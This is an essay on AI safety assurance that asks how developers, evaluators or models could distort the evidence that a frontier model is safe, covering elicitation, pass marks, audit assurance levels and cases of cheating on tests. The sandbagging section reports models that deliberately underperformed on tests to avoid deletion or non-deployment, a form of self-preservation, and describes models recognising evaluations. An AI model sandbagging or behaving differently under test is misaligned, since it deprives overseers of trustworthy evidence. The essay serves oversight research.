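# Treating the Developer or Evaluator as the Adversary in AI Safety Assurance

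## Who produces the evidence that an AI model is safe

AI safety assurance is the work of showing, with tests, documents and arguments, that the risks of an AI model are acceptable. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and a few abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. A model's developer, the company that trains it, usually runs the main tests, publishes the results and decides whether to release it. Third-party evaluators, which include security firms, non-profit groups and government institutes, run further tests with access that the developer grants.

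Regulators, customers and the public mostly cannot repeat these tests because they lack the unreleased versions of the model, the test questions and often the computing budget. How much they should trust the results therefore depends on who produced them and how those people could have changed them. Judging this requires first knowing who produces each piece of evidence, and when.

### From training to release

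GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, followed the usual sequence. While the model was still in development, OpenAI's staff ran the first dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something hazardous. Based on those results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

That level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework. This is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI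 wrote this definition, ran the tests and judged whether the results met it.

Because of this judgement, the framework required OpenAI to protect even its internal use of the model well before the launch. OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply and delayed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports.

The next tests covered the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to keep users from getting at a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested Astra on its own set of cyber "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

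Outside evaluators then tested Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested several versions, including a "helpful-only" one that does not refuse dangerous requests. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra three sets of hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. It had little time and could not complete the tests that involved long tasks with tools.

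Most readers learned of these outside findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card describes a new model's tests, results and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it on the day of release. Some developers also publish a risk report, which uses such results to argue for an overall judgement of risk. The developer writes both documents and can revise them. Within three weeks of the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI also made the release decision, concluding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity but that stronger safeguards made a release acceptable.

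### Elicitation and the pass mark

A test score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the evaluator's effort to bring out all that the model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A capable model may fail because it has no debugger, it runs out of time, or its training leads it to refuse the task. Evaluators who want to know the limits of a model's abilities therefore switch off its safeguards. Those limits differ from what an ordinary user could get out of the product, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* cautions readers against confusing the two.

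Astra's hacking tests show how much testing arrangements can matter. OpenAI's own experts gave the model source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and let it work without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a web browser. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, which used isolated environments without public internet access, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the targets differed as well as the tools, the two results do not contradict each other, and nobody can tell from them how much of the gap is due to elicitation.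 Still, a reader who had seen only Irregular's result would have had much less reason to call the model Critical.

To turn a score into a verdict, the developer also needs a capability threshold. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer hopes the model scores below the threshold, because a higher score counts as a sign of danger. For biological risk, OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra had reached "High", the level below Critical. It set the threshold for three tests at about the 80th percentile of expert scores, and for the fourth at the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

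| Test of laboratory knowledge | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how the evaluator scores the questions the model declined to answer. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes, which put Astra comfortably above the 80% threshold, and treated the model as High. A developer with other motives could have truthfully reported a score of 63.33%, well below the threshold.

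The thresholds for the Critical level in biology have weaker support. OpenAI replaced two of its three older tests with three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data. It said thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a statistical baseline. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on every test, sometimes by a wide margin. On a test of predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, it scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. On the remaining older test, which concerns the design of viral shells for gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against 0.600, and a somewhat lower threshold or somewhat better elicitation might have changed the verdict.

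### The safety case

Someone has to argue from evaluation scores to a release decision. The fullest form of that argument is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a particular system in a particular setting is acceptable. Engineers used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways long before AI developers took an interest in them. A system card seldom lays out its argument so formally, but a reader can usually reconstruct it.

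Take GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated that model below Critical because in testing it had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Written out as a safety case, the argument has four parts:

1. The harm in question requires this ability.
2. The tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. The model on sale is no more capable than the model that OpenAI tested.

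The scores support only the third claim. The second claim depends on elicitation and the choice of tests, and the fourth depends on the identity of the model. Outsiders largely have to rely on the developer's word for both.

With Astra, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause harm. It had to argue that the safeguards would hold, and that argument has the same gap. A refusal rate of 91.5% is reassuring to the extent that the jailbreaks were as good as those a determined attacker would write. According to the system card, OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks for one group of jailbreak tests, and took half of those attacks from a model that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

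### One evaluation in detail: Zero Energy

The best recent example of an outside test is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a whole attack by itself. In April, a model became the first to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had planted a route into it. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

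The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the internal network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The run that made the headlines was the fastest, at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50.

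The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November with its cyber safeguards off, so the results describe the model's ability and not the behaviour of the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other limits. Automated security controls were running, but no human team was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users, and the models had no internet access. The institute had been careful about such access since August, when agents in an earlier cyber test used it to act against real people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This precaution protects bystanders, but it may also remove a tool that a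 real attacker would have.

An error in the setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over such a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The institute disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately. It also concluded that the runs support OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the condition about carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal.

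### Why a failure proves less than a success

The institute called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", and OpenAI likewise described its own evaluations as a lower bound. The same is true of all testing for dangerous abilities. If a model breaks into a network, it has the ability to do so, however clumsy the prompt or small the budget, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not draw it out.

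Successes need checking too, as the setup error shows. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI could work this out because a successful run leaves a working attack and a record of the steps that led to it. The record of a failed run shows what the model tried, but it is little evidence of what the model could have done with a better prompt or another day.

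GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but according to Thesis9, the institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text to work with or different prompting. A model can also fail repeatedly by chance. One that succeeds on one run in ten has about a 28% probability (0.9¹²) of failing 12 runs in a row, and it takes 29 runs for the probability of failing them all to drop below 5%. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for a poor prompt or a time limit that is too short, because those affect every run.

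"We found no danger" is the easiest claim for a dishonest evaluator to manufacture. Faking a model's success at a dangerous task requires inventing a record or slipping the model the answer, but an evaluator can fake a failure by doing less, such as shortening the runs, leaving out a tool, or testing a version that refuses. Each of these omissions looks like the ordinary budget or scheduling decisions that honest evaluators make every week. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, because the reassuring finding is that nobody broke through, and attackers who don't try hard will reliably produce that result.

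### The conflict of interest

The developer is best placed to do all this well. It has every version of the model, the training records, staff who know how the model tends to behave, and months to test. It also gains the most from a favourable result, because a release brings in revenue and customers, while a finding of danger leads to delay and expensive safeguards, as it did with Astra.

OpenAI still reported that finding, which deserves some weight because companies rarely invent results that make them miss a launch date. It deserves less than it first appears to, because a high danger rating in cybersecurity also advertises a powerful product, and in August OpenAI was already offering vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. No developer has a comparable reason to publicise that its model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a low score in biology has no commercial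 drawback. OpenAI's candour about hacking is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle an awkward result in biology.

An outside evaluator such as the AI Security Institute does not sell the model, so it has no commercial stake in the launch. But it can test a pre-release version with the safeguards off only if the developer provides one.

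## What it means to treat the developer or evaluator as an adversary

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In most work on AI safety, the attacker is a malicious user or the model itself, but it can also be one of the people who produce the safety evidence. A designer of safety tests can then ask whether the results would still be convincing if the people producing them were willing to cheat. Asking this doesn't imply suspicion of those people, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without suspecting its clerks.

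Suppose a company must show that its model solves under 20% of 200 hazardous tasks, which means 39 or fewer. With strong elicitation, the model's true success rate is 26%, so it will solve about 52. If the tasks behave like independent draws, an honest test will give a count of 39 or lower by luck about 2% of the time. To be confident of passing, the company has to keep about 13 successes out of the count.

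### Goals, knowledge, powers and limits

The company wants both a favourable verdict and a capable product. Making the model worse at everything would secure the verdict but drive away customers. Removing only the hazardous ability would be a real fix, leaving the company nothing to hide. A dishonest company therefore wants a model that scores below 20% in the test and works at full strength afterwards. The main weakness of this plan is that somebody may notice the difference between the model's performance in the test and in use.

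The company knows the pass mark, has usually tested the model before any outsider, and can often guess which records an auditor will request. It may also have seen the test questions. It chooses the training data, the version of the model that outsiders receive, and the tools and time they get to test it. It decides which documents they can read and often has a say in what they publish.

A developer can also withdraw from an assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

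The threat model needs limits too, because no evidence could withstand an adversary who can do anything. It is reasonable to assume that the company cannot break well-studied encryption, cannot count on hundreds of employees to stay silent, and cannot stop users from discovering what a released model can do. The company also has a launch date to meet, so it will prefer quick manipulations that involve few people.

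### From bias to fraud

Misconduct comes in degrees, and the mildest form requires no intent. A team that counts 52 successes will probably check them for errors and strike out the doubtful ones. If the first count had been 38, the same team might have stopped there. Each correction may be fair, but the team looks only for errors that lower the count.

Outsiders who find a weak argument often cannot tell whether bias produced it. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey about how people used the model. Flaws like these can come from haste, wishful thinking or deliberate choice.

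Selective reporting means knowing about less welcome results and leaving them out. A company might test its model with three sets of tools, get scores of 17%, 22% and 26%, and publish only the 17%. It could also repeat the test with the strongest setup and publish only a passing run. If each of ten independent runs has a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one is 18%.

A company deliberately evades a rule when it follows the wording but designs the test to produce a low score. Suppose the rule sets no minimum time for each attempt, and the staff know the model needs two hours for many of the tasks. They stop every attempt after one hour and disclose the limit. Everything they publish is true, but the test no longer measures what the regulator wanted to know.

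Fraud involves a false statement or record. For example, the company reports a result of 38 instead of 52, or gives the evaluator a weakened copy of the model and says it is the release model.

Auditors often use a simpler division. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates unintentional errors from fraud, which is intentional deception. On that definition, knowingly publishing the best of three scores can count as fraud even if every sentence is accurate. The finer division is still useful because investigators have to look for different evidence in each case. A false record may contradict a true one elsewhere, and selective reporting leaves unpublished runs. Evasion leaves a test plan with a defensible reason for every choice, while bias may show up only as a pattern across many decisions.

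### Four kinds of adversary

A developer that wants to pass is the most powerful adversary because it controls the model. It is most tempted to cheat when the model scores slightly above the highest passing score, because a small, deniable change would be enough to pass. A company whose model solves 5% of the hazardous tasks has no need to cheat, and one whose model solves 80% would have to hide 121 successes.

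A paid evaluator that wants repeat business has fewer options, but it can set a short time limit, accept the developer's account of a doubtful run or soften its wording. Even an evaluator that mainly needs continued access faces this pressure. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced its judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator trying to mislead its readers would be unlikely to disclose any of this.

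METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public despite their relationship. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Other evaluators gain from alarming results. A firm that sells defences, a charity whose donors fear AI or a researcher who hopes for headlines might want a model to score above 20% when its true rate is 14%. They could count partial solutions as successes, slip hints into the prompts or publicise only the most dramatic run. The record of a successful run could expose these tricks, but only if the evaluator releases it, and evaluators often have a good reason to withhold records of hazardous tasks.

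The adversary may also be a single employee or team acting against the company's policy. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might delete 13 awkward successes before anyone senior sees them. The company's leaders would then sign a false statement in good faith, and an auditor who interviewed them would find them sincere. Such a manager controls fewer records than the company does and also has to deceive colleagues. A second internal team that repeats the test therefore has a fair chance of exposing the fraud, though a much smaller one if the order came from the company's leaders.

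### Sandbagging by developers and by models

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Van der Weij and colleagues defined the term for AI in 2024 and used it both for developers who arrange a low score and for models that produce one on their own.

Companies were deceiving evaluators in this way before language models existed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) collects several cases. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks. HP programmed a firmware update to take effect after several months, so its printers accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them later.

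Deception can also arise without anyone planning it. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to weed out the fast replicators by measuring replication in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

A language model can come to treat its developer or evaluator as an adversary by reasoning about its situation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test but submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. On a biology test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high score would prevent its deployment and planned some wrong answers, but then reconsidered and gave the right ones.

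Behaviour like this depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. According to O'Brien, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Kovařík and colleagues show how much this matters with the example of a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in the sense that it would rather write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the assistant is aligned. If instead a misaligned assistant recognises every test and behaves well until deployment, it is certain to pass. A clean record then provides no evidence either way, and the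 chance of misalignment stays at 50%.

Evaluation awareness also gives a dishonest developer an excuse. Suppose the company's model officially scores 18%, and users later find that it can solve 26% of the tasks. The developer can claim that the model itself chose to underperform, which Volkswagen's engineers could not plausibly have said of their cars. The claim may even be true, since the model could score 18% whether the developer trained it to fail or just didn't notice that it was holding back. A developer might also notice the problem and decide not to investigate, which is even harder to prove.

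An investigator would need the training data, earlier versions of the model and records of its reasoning to separate these explanations, and the developer holds all of them. The reasoning records are also becoming less useful. When researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce changed who a model believed it was talking to, the reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the laboratory's head, Jacob Steinhardt, as saying that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible".

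### The AI Assurance Levels

How much deception an audit can rule out depends on its depth. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how far they can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. The proposal's cost figures are loose estimates, with a single figure covering the top two levels.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What the auditors assume |
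|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model through an online interface; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents and safeguards | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
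| AAL-3, high | All models, with full internals and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | As for AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | The company has no evasion technique unknown to the designers, and well-studied cryptography is sound |

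An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks testing the model from the example, reach 17% with standard prompts, and truthfully report no sign that the model exceeds the limit. The other nine percentage points depend on sophisticated elicitation, and Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 cannot detect abilities of that kind.

An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read some of the logs. These checks could well expose a company that had published the lowest of three scores, but not if the company had first removed the other two from the records. AAL-2 can therefore catch careless or selective reporting in the areas it samples, but neither it nor AAL-1 rules out deliberate deception.

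Hiding the runs would be much harder at AAL-3, where auditors monitor computing use continuously and can ask to see anything. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, because the company might have compromised the monitoring or colluded with others. They designed AAL-4 for that party. It uses several audit teams that share no dependencies, and it rewards whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

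### Whether the readiness dates have held

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable when they wrote. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow by early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

AAL-2 is behind schedule. No evaluator appears to have published an audit under that label by early December 2026, and Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Parts of AAL-2 did arrive in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access.

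Two pieces of METR's work, published about two weeks apart, show the difference this made. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who see only such a report can find a bad argument in it, but they can't tell whether a result has been left out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more non-public information. However, it covers only one question, whereas AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so everyone else has to rely on METR's word.

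OpenAI has widened access more cautiously. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside the company, examining whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Four months would meet AAL-2's duration requirement, but the access is limited to agreed areas. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this agreement and OpenAI's three others, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

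The date for AAL-3 has not yet passed, but it looks too optimistic. A multiyear engagement could begin early in 2027, but it would need reliable computing records, authority to examine any decision, and auditors the company does not pay. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* still described the scope of AAL-2 and above as the broadest anyone had called for, which suggests that audits in practice did not yet reach it.

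### The argument for assuming the worst

The case for designing assurance to withstand a dishonest developer has four premises: developers have strong incentives to pass safety assessments, they have information that outsiders lack, outsiders are unlikely to detect manipulation, and a wrong verdict could do great harm. If all four hold, safety evidence should convince even someone who does not trust the developer. Each premise faces a serious objection.

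Despite these incentives, most staff are probably honest, and many probably took the job because they worry about the risks. But even a small chance of cheating greatly weakens the evidence from a passed test. In honest tests, a safer model with a true success rate of 14% passes about 99% of the time and the company's model about 2%, so a pass is roughly 50 times as likely from the safer model. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody would rig a failing test, the company's model passes about 12% of the time, and a pass is only about eight times as likely from the safer one. A reader who believes that nine in ten developers are honest therefore still has to discount every favourable result. This also hurts honest developers, because they have no way to show that they are honest.

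Few people dispute that developers hold private information, and some of the secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic points out that certain details, if published, would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive facts about training. But developers keep a great deal secret. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks government institutes, though they too depend on the companies for access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, while some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use long before then.

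The practical objection to treating developers as adversaries is that access is mostly voluntary, and a company that feels accused may withdraw it. METR offered its silent exit option to four competitors and in return saw their most capable internal models and the raw records of those models' reasoning. A more suspicious design might have attracted no companies. But access grew in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents with misaligned models had given outsiders more reason for doubt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators so that others could verify that companies were slowing down. Suspicion evidently does not always lead companies to withdraw access, and a rule that applies to every developer is less insulting than a check on one. Companies can still end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become awkward, which is when outsiders most need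 access.

Detection is weak partly because there is often nothing definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or refuted. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, examines the same difficulty in 21 laws, agreements and policies. For each one, it compares the access needed to get the required evidence with the access that an independent verifier can obtain. It gives its most severe rating to gaps that verifiers could not close with the tools now in wide use.

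A developer caught cheating would lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments. But if a company weighs only money, this deters it only when the loss multiplied by the probability of exposure exceeds the gain. If that probability is 5%, the loss must be more than 20 times the gain. Exposure is unlikely when detection is weak, and evaluation awareness makes it even less likely because intent becomes harder to prove. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests despite having a valuable reputation. A manager trying to meet a launch date has even less reason to be deterred, since the company would bear most of the loss.

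Reputation probably restrains conduct more when outsiders would notice it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and did neither. The reviewers would have noticed a veto, but hardly anyone outside a company would notice a weak prompt or a missing tool.

A false pass could do more harm than a false alarm. It could help somebody spread a pathogen, whereas a false alarm may lose a developer months of sales. Sceptics answer that full verification is too burdensome. Audit fees of a few million dollars are small next to the cost of training a frontier model, but delay, leaked secrets and the shortage of qualified people are bigger problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team.

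Brundage and colleagues accept this trade-off and would use lower assurance levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm. A model that solves 3% of the hazardous tasks needs less scrutiny than one that solves 19%. But a dishonest company would report 3% even if its model solved 19%, so an outsider has to run at least one demanding test before anyone decides how much testing is enough. More money would not yet solve this problem either, because Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible with current technology. A regulator who assumes the worst about the company in the example must either refuse the release or decide whom to trust.

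## How safety evidence can be manipulated

An auditor who won't take a company's word can check every step behind a result, from the choice of tasks to the wording of the report. Most documented manipulations come from marketing, advertising and car emissions. A company wants a high score on a marketing benchmark but a low one on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so some methods for raising scores can be reversed to lower them.

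### Choosing the tasks and the effort

A dangerous-capability evaluation is easy to pass if its tasks are very hard or have little to do with the danger. The company whose model solves about 52 of 200 hazardous tasks passes only if the model solves 39 or fewer. Suppose the model solves 40% of the easier tasks in a large pool and 12% of the harder ones. It would be expected to solve 52 tasks on a test with 100 of each, but only 38 on a test with 50 easier and 150 harder tasks, which is low enough to pass. Every task is genuine, so an auditor can't detect the choice by reading the test. The auditor needs to know who chose the tasks, whether the model had already attempted them, and how it scored on the ones left out.

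Weak elicitation lowers a model's score without any change to the tasks. An auditor can check for this by comparing the test's setup with the one the company uses when it wants a high score. If the company advertises the model's programming ability using a team of agents and a day of computing, but gives a single agent one hour for the hacking test, it should explain why. The auditor can also add harmless tasks on which the model's normal performance is known. If the model does unusually badly on those too, the setup is probably lowering its scores.

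### Training on the test

A developer that has the test questions, or similar ones, can train the model on them, which raises its score on a marketing benchmark. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an auditor should instead look for training that makes the model refuse or fail questions like those in the test while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model can gain from training on material that resembles the test. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They held the training budget constant and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

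Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair against claims about the live ranking, but the experiment still shows that a model can double its score on one test without becoming much better at anything else. An auditor can look for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets, and by searching the training data for the old questions.

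In April 2025, Meta faced rumours, still unproven, that it had trained its Llama 4 models on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's vice-president for generative AI, said this was "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

### Watching what the regulator searches for

A company that doesn't know what an evaluator will test may be able to work it out by watching how the evaluator operates. Reuters, drawing on internal company documents, reported at the end of 2025 that Meta had done something similar in Japan the year before. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) carries the report. Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide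 would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

The regulators were judging Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The aim, according to the documents, was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months the staff were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

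Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this wasn't misleading because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The defence has some force, since a deleted advertisement can't cheat anyone. But the regulators were treating their search results as a sample of all the advertisements on the platforms, and Meta's special attention to those results made them look cleaner than the rest. This account relies on Reuters's description of Meta's own documents, and no court or regulator has made a finding on the Japanese episode.

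*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a company can manipulate an audit when it can see the queries. In one example, an auditor tests whether a system that answers yes or no favours one of two groups of people by sending it 200 queries about each group. The company can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers, since 1% of 200 is two. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400 queries, the chance of catching either change is only about 10%. Auditors should therefore find out who could see their queries, and compare the answers they received with those given to ordinary users.

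### Submitting a special version

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the best-documented case of a product that behaved differently under test. In 2006 the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. When they could not find a design that met the limits and would also sell well, they wrote software that recognised the published speed patterns of the official laboratory test. The car ran its full emission controls during the test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

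According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen told regulators that this update would fix durability and emissions problems.

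The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and published the discrepancy in March 2014. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations. The regulators tested the cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained "defeat devices", the legal term for such software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statement. Its general counsel told the court it was doing so "because it is guilty on all three counts", Fortune (2017) reported.

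In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled charges similar to those against Volkswagen for more than a billion dollars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The official test nevertheless remained predictable enough for Volkswagen's software to recognise. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, according to the timeline in its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

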